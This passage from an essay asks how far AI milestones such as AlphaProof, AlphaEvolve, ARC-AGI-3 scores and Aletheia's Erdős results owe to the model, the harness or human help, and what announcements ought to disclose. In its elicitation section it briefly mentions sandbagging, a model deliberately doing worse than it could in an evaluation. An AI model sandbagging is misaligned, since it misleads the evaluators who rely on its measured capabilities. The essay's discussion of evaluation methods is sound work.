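Another approach is to ask what the result would have been with something else in the model's or the harness's place. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, gives a general definition for this kind of question. The efficacy of a cause $C$, compared with an alternative $C'$, is

$$E(C\,\&\,W)-E(C'\,\&\,W')$$

where $E$ is the size of the effect and $W$ and $W'$ are the background conditions, which should be the same as far as possible.

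The AlphaProof Nexus tests on nine Erdős problems allow two such comparisons. In the basic loop, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved nine more problems than either of the smaller Gemini models. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the full harness's extra machinery added no solved problems to the basic loop's total. These differences depend on which alternative is used for comparison. A rival company's best model might also have solved all nine, in which case Gemini 3.1 Pro's contribution relative to that model would be zero.

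Northcott illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Sherlock Holmes shoots Moriarty, but if he hadn't, Watson would have. Holmes's shot made all the difference compared with nobody shooting, but none compared with Watson shooting. AlphaEvolve's improvement to a Google chip is similar, because other design tools later found the same change.

When a discovery is rare, comparing models in the same harness takes many runs. FunSearch reached the 512-point cap set in 4 of 140 runs. To be 95% confident that another model had a lower success rate, researchers would need to see about 104 runs in a row fail, so five or ten failures would be weak evidence.

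The hardest alternative to test is people with the same tools but no model. People have beaten some of AlphaEvolve's and FunSearch's results with conventional tools, but only after the announcements, when they knew what was possible. A fairer trial would assign open problems at random to two groups of mathematicians. Both would get the same evaluators, computing budget and deadline, but only one would get the language model. This would measure how much the model adds to what experts can already do, which no comparison between models or harnesses can measure. The trial would be expensive, and the result might apply only to the kind of problem tested.

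### Why there is no single percentage

These measurements may not combine into one figure, such as 70% model and 30% harness. Geneticists have long argued over a similar question, how much of a trait comes from genes and how much from the environment. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006), a reprint of a 1974 paper, the geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that when causes interact to produce a single event, nobody can say how much of it each cause contributed. In his example, when two bricklayers build a wall together, the number of bricks each has laid is a fair measure of his share. But when one worker only prepares mortar for the other, comparing the amounts of mortar and brick doesn't show who contributed more.

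Some of the credit for AlphaProof's olympiad result can be divided naturally, and some can't. AlphaGeometry 2 solved one problem and AlphaProof solved three, so it is reasonable to give AlphaGeometry 2 seven of the 28 points and AlphaProof 21. On Problem 1, however, people translated the question, Gemini proposed the answer and AlphaProof proved it. The seven points for that problem have no natural division, because all three steps were needed to produce a proof that could be marked.

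*Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober 2010, first published in 1988) begins with a case where a division makes sense. A particle's acceleration can be due partly to gravity and partly to electricity, and physicists can calculate each contribution separately. A plant's height is different, because no plant grows without both genes and an environment. Sober concludes that "there is no such thing as the way science apportions causal responsibility", and that each science has to be understood separately.

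Northcott disagrees with that conclusion and thinks his own definition covers both cases, but his definition doesn't produce percentages that add up to 100. A plant 145 centimetres tall would have no height without genes or without an environment, so each is responsible for the full 145 centimetres. Lenat thought that neither he nor EURISKO could have won the Traveller tournament alone, so his 60/40 split must have measured something else, perhaps how many of the ideas or how much of the work came from each.

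Shares of variance don't avoid the problem. Lewontin pointed out that they describe a particular population and change when its mix of genes or environments changes. *MedicalHarness*'s ratio likewise changed when two models dropped out. Shares of variance also differ from the results of other reasonable methods on the same data. For the four Astra scores, the variance method gives 86% to the harness, 8% to reasoning and 6% to the interaction, while the Shapley value gives 77% to the harness and 23% to reasoning. The variance method squares the effects, which gives the larger one a greater share.

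Lewontin recognized an exception for causes whose effects add up, as they do in the two-model comparison on SWE-bench Verified Mini. Changing the harness added 34 points and changing the model added 22, whichever was changed first. But the 34 points still depend on the baseline, because they are the difference between SWE-Agent and HAL Generalist. If the baseline were a better harness, the harness's share of the credit would shrink, even though SWE-Agent would be the same.

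Lewontin went on to call estimates of variance shares useless, which is too harsh for benchmarks, where the shares can help plan an evaluation even if no one treats them as credit. Hardy and colleagues used their estimates to decide how to allocate an evaluation budget. They found that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75.

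Instead, Lewontin wanted geneticists to study the norm of reaction, a table of how each genotype develops in each environment. He thought this was impossible for complex human traits because nobody can raise the same genotype in many different environments. But AI researchers can run a model with fixed weights in as many harnesses as they can afford. They can use the resulting table of scores to answer practical questions they couldn't answer with a percentage, such as whether a cheaper model would do as well in a better harness, or whether a new model still needs the old harness.

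## How far human help should lower the weight of a milestone

Most people who hear about a milestone hear about one result from one system, without a table of scores for several models in several harnesses, and have to decide how much it should change their view of AI. Some researchers would give a result much less weight if people helped to produce it, and others would hardly lower its weight. A third view is that later models will need less help, so any discount is temporary.

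### Skill that developers can buy

François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI benchmarks, made the case for a heavy discount in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can buy as much skill as they like with prior knowledge or training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. His full formula averages over many tasks, but its core is a ratio:

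$$\frac{\text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}$$

Generalization difficulty is how far a task goes beyond the solutions the system already has. Priors are the relevant knowledge it starts with, and experience is the relevant information it gains along the way. Suppose the mathematician stores the best known packing for every number of circles up to 50 in her harness. The system then gets perfect scores on those numbers, but its priors are huge and the task requires no generalization, so the ratio is close to zero. ARC Prize calls this kind of performance "a measure of the developer's cleverness".

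Chollet's standard is developer-aware generalization, the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has met before. This is stricter than the usual test, which requires only that the task be new to the system. Packing 31 circles is new to a system that has practised on up to 30. But if the mathematician already knew a good way to pack 31 and wrote a routine for it, success shows only that her routine works. *ARC-AGI-3* compares the right test conditions to those of a person who enters a testing centre without any briefing.

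Developers can also put knowledge into a model's weights, so removing the harness isn't enough to meet this standard. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on its earlier puzzles, the model's reasoning matched the numbers in the grid to the correct ARC colours, though the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the colours. ARC Prize concluded that the training data probably contained a lot of ARC material. A score achieved without a harness may therefore need to count for less too.

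A milestone can still show substantial progress after a heavy discount for human help. When the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, Chollet said that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% in the minimal Standard harness. That was real progress by Chollet's standard, even without the further 36 points Astra gained with OpenAI's memory features. TNW reports that Mike Knoop, ARC Prize's co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". His statement is compatible with Chollet's, since progress towards AGI can fall well short of it.

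In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that benchmark success doesn't establish general intelligence, which requires robust performance across a wide range of environments. Their argument is a reason to be cautious about benchmarks, but it applies equally to a model without a harness, so it doesn't help decide how much a harness should lower a milestone's weight.

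### The harness as part of the product

The case for a small discount is that people use complete systems. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all sell harnesses, according to TNW. A company deciding whether AI can maintain its software has no reason to subtract the harness's share of a score if it can run the same harness itself. NVIDIA and Strands Agents hold a similar view, though both develop harnesses and so have an interest in it. NVIDIA calls a frontier model "only one component of an AI agent" and reports that its AVO harness took Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Strands Agents said its own result with Opus 5 showed "how much intelligence gets left on the table without a harness".

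People also rely on tools, and an accountant who uses a spreadsheet still gets full credit for the work. The same reasoning applies to a harness if it is general, like a calculator that a student can bring to the next exam, rather than a crib sheet written for a single exam. An inexpensive, reusable harness can therefore count as part of the capability, and testing whether a harness is reusable matters more than measuring its size.

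Some harnesses include very little human help to discount. Karten reports that Continual Harness started two Pokémon games without memory, hand-made tools or game-specific instructions. It reached the early and middle milestones about as efficiently as a hand-crafted harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agents, concludes that a minimal harness with well-chosen tools can do nearly as well as a full-featured one.

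The weak point of this position is that calling a harness reusable is easier than showing that it is, as with Strands' result on public games. A buyer may also get less than the announcement implies. TNW points out that an assembled system scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, while the product on sale is a model, though any developer can switch on the features that OpenAI used.

### Help that later models may not need

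In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave a reason to expect that any discount for human help will shrink. He argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more and more computation beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Building in knowledge helps at first, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from more search and learning. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

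If the pattern continues, later systems will work out for themselves the hints that experts put into harnesses today. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning. It began as a harness that outside researchers put around GPT-3, and OpenAI later built the idea into its o1 model. The olympiad systems that stopped needing a Lean translation are another example.

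In Sutton's account, hand-built systems were often a dead end, and the later successes came from a different approach. A milestone that depends on an expert's hint may therefore be weak evidence of when a system will manage without it. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation. On his view, a general search loop like FunSearch's should remain useful, while a hint about hexagonal patterns should become unnecessary.

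The economist Brad DeLong (2025) reposted the essay in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* and asked which problems are similar enough to search and learning for the lesson to apply. A problem without an evaluator is an obvious case where it might not.

Recent evidence on whether stronger models need less harness is mixed. On the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the scores collected in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* range from 23.2% to 38.8% for GPT-4o, depending on the harness, and from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The spread is 15.6 points for GPT-4o and 4.4 for the Claude models, but the Claude models also had fewer failures left to fix. Moving from the worst harness to the best removed 20% of GPT-4o's failures and 16% of the Claude models', so the difference is much smaller by this measure. The Claude range also combines two models.

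*Beyond the Model* compares DeepSeek models running in an elaborate harness, OpenCode, and in a minimal one. OpenCode did little for R1, helped the intermediate models V3 and V3.1 more, and made almost no difference to V4-Pro, which scored 34.3 with OpenCode and 33.7 with the minimal harness. A score of 34 leaves plenty of room for improvement, so a lack of room is a less likely explanation here, and V4-Pro may really have needed less help.

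*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found that a more capable model can depend more on its harness when tasks are harder. GAIA tests AI assistants on questions that often require tools. Before the experiment, Starace recorded a prediction that more capable models would depend less on the harness, but this held only on the easiest level, and only in one of his analyses. On the next level, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from a structured harness, and its accuracy varied by as much as 28 points between harnesses.

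A harness may help most with tasks at the edge of a model's ability, which would explain all these results. It would help little when a task is far too hard for the model or easy enough to do without a harness. As models improve, harder tasks come to be at the edge, so the discount on any particular task may be temporary. But milestones are usually at the edge when companies announce them, so the next one will probably need its own discount.

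### An example with invented numbers

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a model can solve new research problems without being given the key idea. A company then announces that a system using this model has solved one. How far the estimate should rise depends on how much more likely this success would be if the model had that ability than if it didn't.

If the harness had no knowledge of the task, suppose the chance of success was 30% for a model with the ability and 2% for a model without it. If people had put the key idea into the harness, the chances were 60% and 40%, because even a model without the ability could often fill in the details. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

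$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{P(\text{success}\mid\text{able})}{P(\text{success}\mid\text{not able})}$$

The old odds are 1 to 4. If the harness had no task knowledge, the fraction is 30/2, or 15, so the new odds are 15 to 4.

| What the announcement discloses | Success if able | Success if not able | New estimate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The harness had no task knowledge | 30% | 2% | 79% |
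| The harness carried the key idea | 60% | 40% | 27% |
| Nothing about the harness | 45% | 21% | 35% |

The last row assumes that half of all such projects use each kind of harness. Its estimate is much lower than 53%, the midpoint between 27% and 79%, because projects whose harness supplies the key idea succeed more often and so account for 85% of the successes in this example.

Readers can learn even more when an announcement doesn't mention the harness, because companies like to advertise unaided results. If companies disclosed the harness for 90% of unaided successes and only 30% of aided ones, an announcement that left it out would justify an estimate of 29%, almost the same as if the company had admitted supplying the key idea.

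How far to lower a milestone's weight therefore depends on how well a model without the claimed ability would do in the same harness. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes an extreme case, a common set-up in which the harness makes every critical decision and the model only fills in templates. Average scores are high and the models tie, so a high score is almost no evidence about any of them.

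Rerunning a model without the key idea that humans supplied is a more direct test of whether it could have reached the milestone alone than running a weaker model in the same harness. The weaker model may fail only because it is worse at filling in details.

### Danger, forecasts and purchases

Someone evaluating dangerous capabilities needs to know what harm people could do with a model. Attackers can write prompts and build tools too, so help from prompts and tools shouldn't count against the result. The UK's AI Security Institute warns that without techniques such as agent harnesses, evaluators may greatly underestimate what skilled or malicious users could achieve. These techniques, known as elicitation, get a model to show what it can do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's commitment to connect its model to whichever tools "will maximize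 its performance", with resources matched to those of the attackers it has in mind.

It is sensible to consider only harnesses that the attacker in question has the resources to build. A harness that takes specialists a year to build might be realistic for a government but not for a lone criminal. This limit also changes over time. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* notes that better harnesses could make a model much more dangerous after its developer has released the weights, and that no developer can imitate the whole research community in a test. It suggests forecasting and monitoring for such improvements. It would be a serious mistake for an evaluator to discount a harness-assisted attack because people had helped.

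A forecaster who wants to know how well AI will solve unfamiliar problems should use scores from a harness without task knowledge, though the harness can be a strong one. The Provider Adapter contains no information about ARC-AGI-3's games, so Astra's 98.6% with it is useful evidence for a forecast, at least about tasks of this kind. A buyer needs the score from the set-up they will use, so OpenAI's advice to test models with the settings in its own products suits buyers well.

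Evaluators can also overdo elicitation. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) warns that heavy fine-tuning (further training on examples similar to the test) may give a model abilities it didn't have. With too little elicitation, evaluators may fail to notice that a model is sandbagging (deliberately doing worse than it could). No standard method avoids both errors.

### When a poor harness hides an ability

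Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent inability to learn unfamiliar games on ARC-AGI-3 came from the harness. Sol scored 7.8% before OpenAI changed the memory settings. With retained reasoning and compaction, it completed all six levels of a game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

A failure in a poor harness is only weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. In the invented example, suppose the harness discards so much information that a model with the ability succeeds only 5% of the time, and a model without it 1% of the time. A failure should then lower the estimated chance that the model has the ability from 20% to about 19%. In a strong general harness, where the success rates are 90% and 5%, a failure should lower it from 20% to about 3%.

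Such large effects also occur outside puzzle games. Zhang and colleagues cite results showing that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardized harness and 55.4% in Claude Code on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI, cites a 2024 finding by the evaluation organization METR that elicitation made more difference on some tasks than changing model versions.

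People disagree about how much ability remains hidden. One commenter on the LessWrong post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* doubted that commercial harnesses could improve SWE-bench scores by more than the gap between Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* fits that view, since it puts the advantage of companies' own harnesses over the best open-source ones at 2 to 4 points. The ARC-AGI-3 results show that harnesses can make a far larger difference on other tasks.

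A small token budget can also hide a model's ability. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested models with larger token budgets, compaction and repeated submissions. Newer models reached higher scores when they had large budgets, so a test with a fixed, small budget can understate what they can do by more each year. But some of the repeated submissions came with feedback on whether the last answer was correct, so those results help show what a model can do with a checker, which a new research problem may lack.

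A model that runs out of tokens on a task might still have failed with more. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that hit its token limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. A much larger budget barely improved its success rate. The model was apparently using up its tokens without getting closer to a solution, which makes its failures better evidence that it lacked the ability.

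Removing all the help can also make it unclear what a test measures. In the simplest setup in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, the model had to decide what to do when something went wrong and also copy out the final records. Some weak models scored badly, but their low scores could have come from either bad decisions or failures in copying. A middle version separated the two by having the harness write the records while the model decided whether to retry or skip after a fault.

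## What milestone announcements should disclose

Readers can account for human help in a milestone only if they know what people did, and often only the system's makers know that. In 2026, several groups of researchers proposed ways to report this help. AI companies don't have to follow any of these proposals, and most concern research papers, whereas companies often announce milestones in blog posts.

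### Autonomy levels and interaction cards

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, the Google DeepMind paper on the proof-writing agent Aletheia, suggest rating each AI-assisted result on two scales. One measures autonomy, like the standard levels for self-driving cars. At level H, people produced the core mathematics, and AI gave at most minor help, such as a literature search or a routine proof. At level C, people and AI both contributed something essential. At level A, AI produced the core mathematics "without any essential human intervention". The other scale measures the significance of the result, from 0 to 4. The team placed its own results as follows:

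| Significance | H: mainly human | C: collaboration | A: essentially autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: suitable for an olympiad or student exercise | | | Three Erdős problems |
| 1: new, but too minor for a research paper | | | One Erdős problem |
| 2: publishable in a research journal | Two papers | Two papers | One paper |
| 3: major advance | | | |
| 4: landmark breakthrough | | | |

Rating autonomy and significance on separate scales makes it harder to present an easy result as important just because nobody helped with it. "AI solves decades-old problem without human help" could describe a result rated A0, meaning autonomous but at the lowest level of significance. Level 2 is very broad. It covers most of what professional mathematicians publish, and the team warns that a paper rated A2 doesn't show that AI has caught up with them.

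The autonomy scale measures who produced the mathematics, which can differ from how much each contributor mattered. People posed the questions behind the team's level A paper and corrected minor inaccuracies in some of the Erdős solutions, but neither lowered the rating. If talking to an AI leads a mathematician to a key idea, but the AI contributes no mathematics, the result stays at level H even if the research wouldn't have happened without that conversation.

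The team also proposes human-AI interaction cards, which list in order what people asked for and what each side produced. One card covers a level C paper that grew out of Erdős problem 1051, about whether certain infinite sums are irrational. The sums involve products of neighbouring terms, $a_n a_{n+1}$, in a sequence of whole numbers. According to the card, Aletheia solved the problem people gave it. People then stated and proved a version for longer products, $a_n \cdots a_{n+d-1}$, and asked for a further generalization. Gemini Deep Think suggested raising each term to its own power and gave informal reasons why this might work. People then weakened one of the assumptions, proved the resulting theorem and found examples showing that it was the best possible.

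This is much more informative than "level C", because it shows that AI solved the original problem and people proved the general theorem. The card also links to the raw prompts and outputs, so readers can check the summary. For level C and level A results, Feng and colleagues suggest publishing at least the prompts and outputs that contain the essential new ideas. Researchers can also do this without a card. Acuaviva and Acuaviva named the mathematician who had proposed each of their five main problems, and put the original AI outputs on a website.

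The cards leave out failures, however. The team gave Aletheia 700 problems, including Problem 1051, and it returned 212 possible solutions. Of the 200 that people could grade, 137 were fundamentally flawed, 50 were correct only for a reading of the problem that Erdős hadn't intended, and 13 were correct for the intended problem. Another card shows Aletheia outlining a proof that two mathematicians then completed. Only a footnote elsewhere in the paper mentions that they had given the same prompt to other models and found none of those answers useful. Feng and colleagues disclose all this, but someone who saw only the cards would think success was routine.

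The cards also have no place for ablations, although the paper reports a useful one. Deep Think, using the same base model without Aletheia's harness, solved eight of the 13 Erdős problems with about twice the compute per problem. The comparison favours Aletheia because the team chose problems that Aletheia had solved. It still suggests that the model could have produced many of these solutions without Aletheia's cycle of writing, checking and revising. Deep Think failed on all three prompts behind the level A paper, so the harness probably deserves more credit there.

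### What other researchers ask for

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) has the widest support of these proposals. A 16-person working group wrote it after a conference at Leiden University and published it on June 2. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and one copy of the declaration's website listed 2,616 signatories. The Edinburgh Mathematical Society called it "timely and important" in a welcoming 2026 notice with the same title.

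The working group wants every mathematics paper to include a "Tool and computational resource disclosure" section, covering language models, proof assistants and other software. It doesn't specify what the section should contain and expects the format to evolve. When authors can't trace where an AI tool's ideas came from, they should say so.

The declaration also criticizes how companies announce results. Press releases and blog posts often appear without a paper or the information experts need to evaluate the claim, and coverage then tends to overstate the role of the tools and undervalue the earlier human work they depend on. The working group wants mathematicians to keep publishing in peer-reviewed venues and to use press releases only in support. But it acknowledges that mathematicians have no recognized say in companies' decisions, so it can only call on mathematicians and companies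 that work together to meet the standards it sets for everyone else.

The declaration reserves credit and responsibility for people. Feng and colleagues also kept Aletheia off their papers' bylines, because an author has to answer for everything in a paper. This is a sensible rule about responsibility, but it makes disclosure more important, because a paper may have only human authors on its byline even when AI generated all the mathematics.

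Gideoni and colleagues ask more specifically that anyone presenting a discovery disclose the domain knowledge and search set-up behind it, because these may have contributed more than the search method. Without these details, other researchers may be unable to reproduce the discovery or build on it. The disclosure would include the expert hints in a default prompt, which naming only the software would leave out.

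The most thorough scheme is in *From Formulation to Articulation* (Tian and Narayanan, 2026), a survey of AI-assisted results in information theory, the mathematics of communication and data compression. The scheme divides research into four stages: formulating the problem, solving it, verifying the solution and explaining it. Verification has separate scales for reasoning and calculations.

| What authors report | Lowest level | Highest level |
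|---|---|---|
| Formulation | People supplied a specific problem | AI identified the question |
| Solution | Direct prompting | Automatic search or agents in a harness |
| Checking the reasoning | No complete check | Formal proof |
| Checking the calculations | None needed for the proof | Independently repeated or formally verified |
| Explanation | Mostly written by AI | Organized by people |

Unlike DeepMind's two scales, this scheme separates how a result came about from how well anyone has checked it. In one of its cases, Dimitris Papailiopoulos used several AI models to estimate, to within a hundredth of a bit, the capacity of the binary deletion channel, which loses some of the bits sent through it. The numerical work came with rigorous certificates, but he wrote that he didn't fully understand the proof. Tian and Narayanan inferred that nobody had completely checked the argument connecting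 the calculations to the claim. They judge a proof by its weakest essential step, so they called the result provisional.

Tian and Narayanan also found that they couldn't classify eight of about 20 cases, because the papers didn't clearly describe how the researchers had worked with the AI. For example, GPT-5.5 Pro reportedly found a counterexample to a ten-year-old conjecture about entropy, but the published account doesn't establish whether it took one prompt or a long conversation. They don't ask for percentages of credit, because measuring by time, text, originality or importance would give different figures.

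### What computer scientists expect and what they write

*Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) asked 109 computer scientists how necessary it was to disclose AI use in 21 research tasks, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). The average rating was 2.95. Generating synthetic data scored 4.02 and proposing hypotheses 3.54, while editing text for readability was near the bottom. Ratings rose by about half a point when the AI did most of the work with loose supervision, and fell by nearly as much when people did most of it. The participants volunteered, so they may care more about disclosure than most researchers do.

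The researchers compared these expectations with 13,867 disclosure statements from papers at two conferences. Editing text was by far the most common disclosure, appearing in 96.5% of the statements at one conference and 81.4% at the other, although participants thought it one of the least necessary. Most participants (71%) expected authors to take responsibility for the AI-assisted work, but authors did so in only 23% of the statements at one conference and 2% at the other. One statement appeared word for word in 95 submissions, and a detector flagged it as AI-generated. Mohapatra and Pruthi suspect some authors write disclosures to comply with a rule rather than to inform anyone.

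They recommend a template in which researchers list the tasks they used AI for, describe how they checked its work and take responsibility for the result. This suits an ordinary paper, in which readers assume that people did the work unless told otherwise. Readers of a milestone claim are likely to assume that the AI did the work, so the announcement has to disclose the human help. Fewer than half of the participants wanted a disclosure to name the model, but a milestone announcement has to name it because a claim about what a model can do means little otherwise.

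### Penalties, secrets and gaming

A company that discloses giving its AI system an expert hint may look less impressive than a rival that says nothing. Mohapatra and Pruthi acknowledge that disclosing AI use may similarly make readers think less of a paper. The evidence they cite is mixed. In a study by Akpinar and colleagues, readers gave abstracts written entirely by AI the lowest scores for quality and trust. But readers also speculated about who had written the text when there was no disclosure, and adding a disclosure settled their suspicions and increased trust. That study tested AI help with writing, so it is only indirect evidence about human help with AI milestones.

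It is better for a journal, contest or benchmark to ask every team the same questions than to rely on teams to volunteer information, because a missing answer is then obvious. The organizers of First Proof's second round ran the systems themselves and then released the costs, logs, referee reports and harness code, so no team could gain by staying silent. ARC Prize labels each score with the harness that produced it.

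The first round, which had no such arrangement, shows the problem with leaving disclosure to the companies. DeepMind reported that it had pasted the questions into Aletheia unmodified, made two runs with different base models and counted the better answer to each question. According to Feng and colleagues, OpenAI acknowledged that people had guided its model but didn't disclose how. DeepMind competes with OpenAI, but if its account is right, nobody can fairly compare Aletheia's six accepted answers with OpenAI's five.

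Companies also have commercial reasons to keep prompts and budgets private, and these are a reasonable defence for withholding a general harness that a rival could copy. But hints about a particular problem lose most of their commercial value once the company has solved it, so this is a poor defence for withholding them, and they are the hints readers most need to know about.

A rounded dollar figure for computing costs would be far more useful than a relative one, and it need not reveal how the system works. Feng and colleagues give Aletheia's computing costs for First Proof only as multiples of what it used on Erdős problem 1051. Readers can see that one question took far more computing than the others, but they can't compare the cost with that of another company's system or with a mathematician's salary.

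The third objection is that rating autonomy would encourage people to chase the highest level. Tao cites Goodhart's law (a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure) and argues that AI companies have financial incentives to pursue achievements that are easy to quote. Feng and colleagues add that mathematicians can get more publicity by overstating AI's part in their own work. A team that wanted a level A rating could build its expertise into the harness before the first prompt, or describe a substantial correction as minor.

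Scales for rating AI autonomy differ. In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), the highest level is "AI as Research Associate", in which a person brings the idea, outlines the plan and periodically redirects the work. Feng and colleagues would probably put much of that work at level C on their scale. A company could therefore truthfully claim "the highest level of autonomy" without saying whose scale it had used.

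These are good reasons not to publish a level by itself. Tian and Narayanan leave a level blank when the evidence is missing, and they would credit AI with originating a question only with substantial evidence of how people had framed the task. OpenAI's private prompts would not meet that standard, so the suggestion that its model posed some of its own problems would remain unproven. Specific facts are harder to inflate than a label. A company could lie about making 12 attempts, but it would have less room to argue over what "autonomous" means. Asking for facts about each result also makes it harder to copy someone else's statement.

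### A disclosure form for AlphaProof's result

Together, the proposals suggest a nine-item form. The items on formulation and checking follow Tian and Narayanan, and those on hints and the harness follow Gideoni and colleagues. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* calls for disclosure of computing resources, and Tao complains that people often leave out the number of attempts. The items on problem choice, selection and ablations cover information that an interaction card can omit.

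AlphaProof's 2024 olympiad result shows why the form should record who prepared the system's input. On Tian and Narayanan's formulation scale, AlphaProof would get the lowest level because people supplied the problems. The 2025 systems that read the same kind of problem in English would get the same level, so the scale wouldn't show that people translated AlphaProof's problems into Lean by hand. DeepMind's autonomy scale is also hard to apply. AlphaProof found the proofs, which suggests level A, but it couldn't start until people had translated the problems, which could count as essential help.

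The table compares what Google DeepMind made public in July 2024 with what the *Nature* paper added in November 2025.

| Item | Public in July 2024 | Added in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Problem choice:** who chose the problems? | The olympiad set all six | Nothing significant |
| **Formulation:** who prepared the input? | People translated the problems by hand | An automatic translator later got three of them right |
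| **Hints:** what did people tell the system about how to solve them? | Not addressed | General examples for writing variants and proposing answers, with no reported hints about the contest problems |
| **Harness origin:** who built it, and for what? | A brief outline of a general system for proofs in Lean | The search method, about 100 extra theorems and the procedure for training on variants |
| **Attempts:** how many, including failures? | Four of six problems solved | 500 candidate answers for each of four problems |
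| **Compute:** how much, and for how long? | Up to three days for some problems | About 180,000 TPU-days to prepare the training problems and train the network |
| **Selection:** how did the system or its makers choose the output? | Not explained | AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each candidate answer |
| **Checking:** who or what checked it? | Lean and two expert judges | Nothing significant |
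| **Ablations:** what happened without each part? | None | Results on past problems with different amounts of search and special training |

The announcement covered problem choice, formulation and checking well. Its most misleading omissions concerned attempts and selection, because readers could not tell that another model had proposed the answers. That information appeared 16 months later, although one sentence would have been enough: "Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed 500 answers to each problem, and AlphaProof tried to rule out the wrong ones."

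Even the *Nature* paper has gaps on compute and ablations. It doesn't report how many chips were used in the contest, or how ordinary search performs when given as much computing as the special training.
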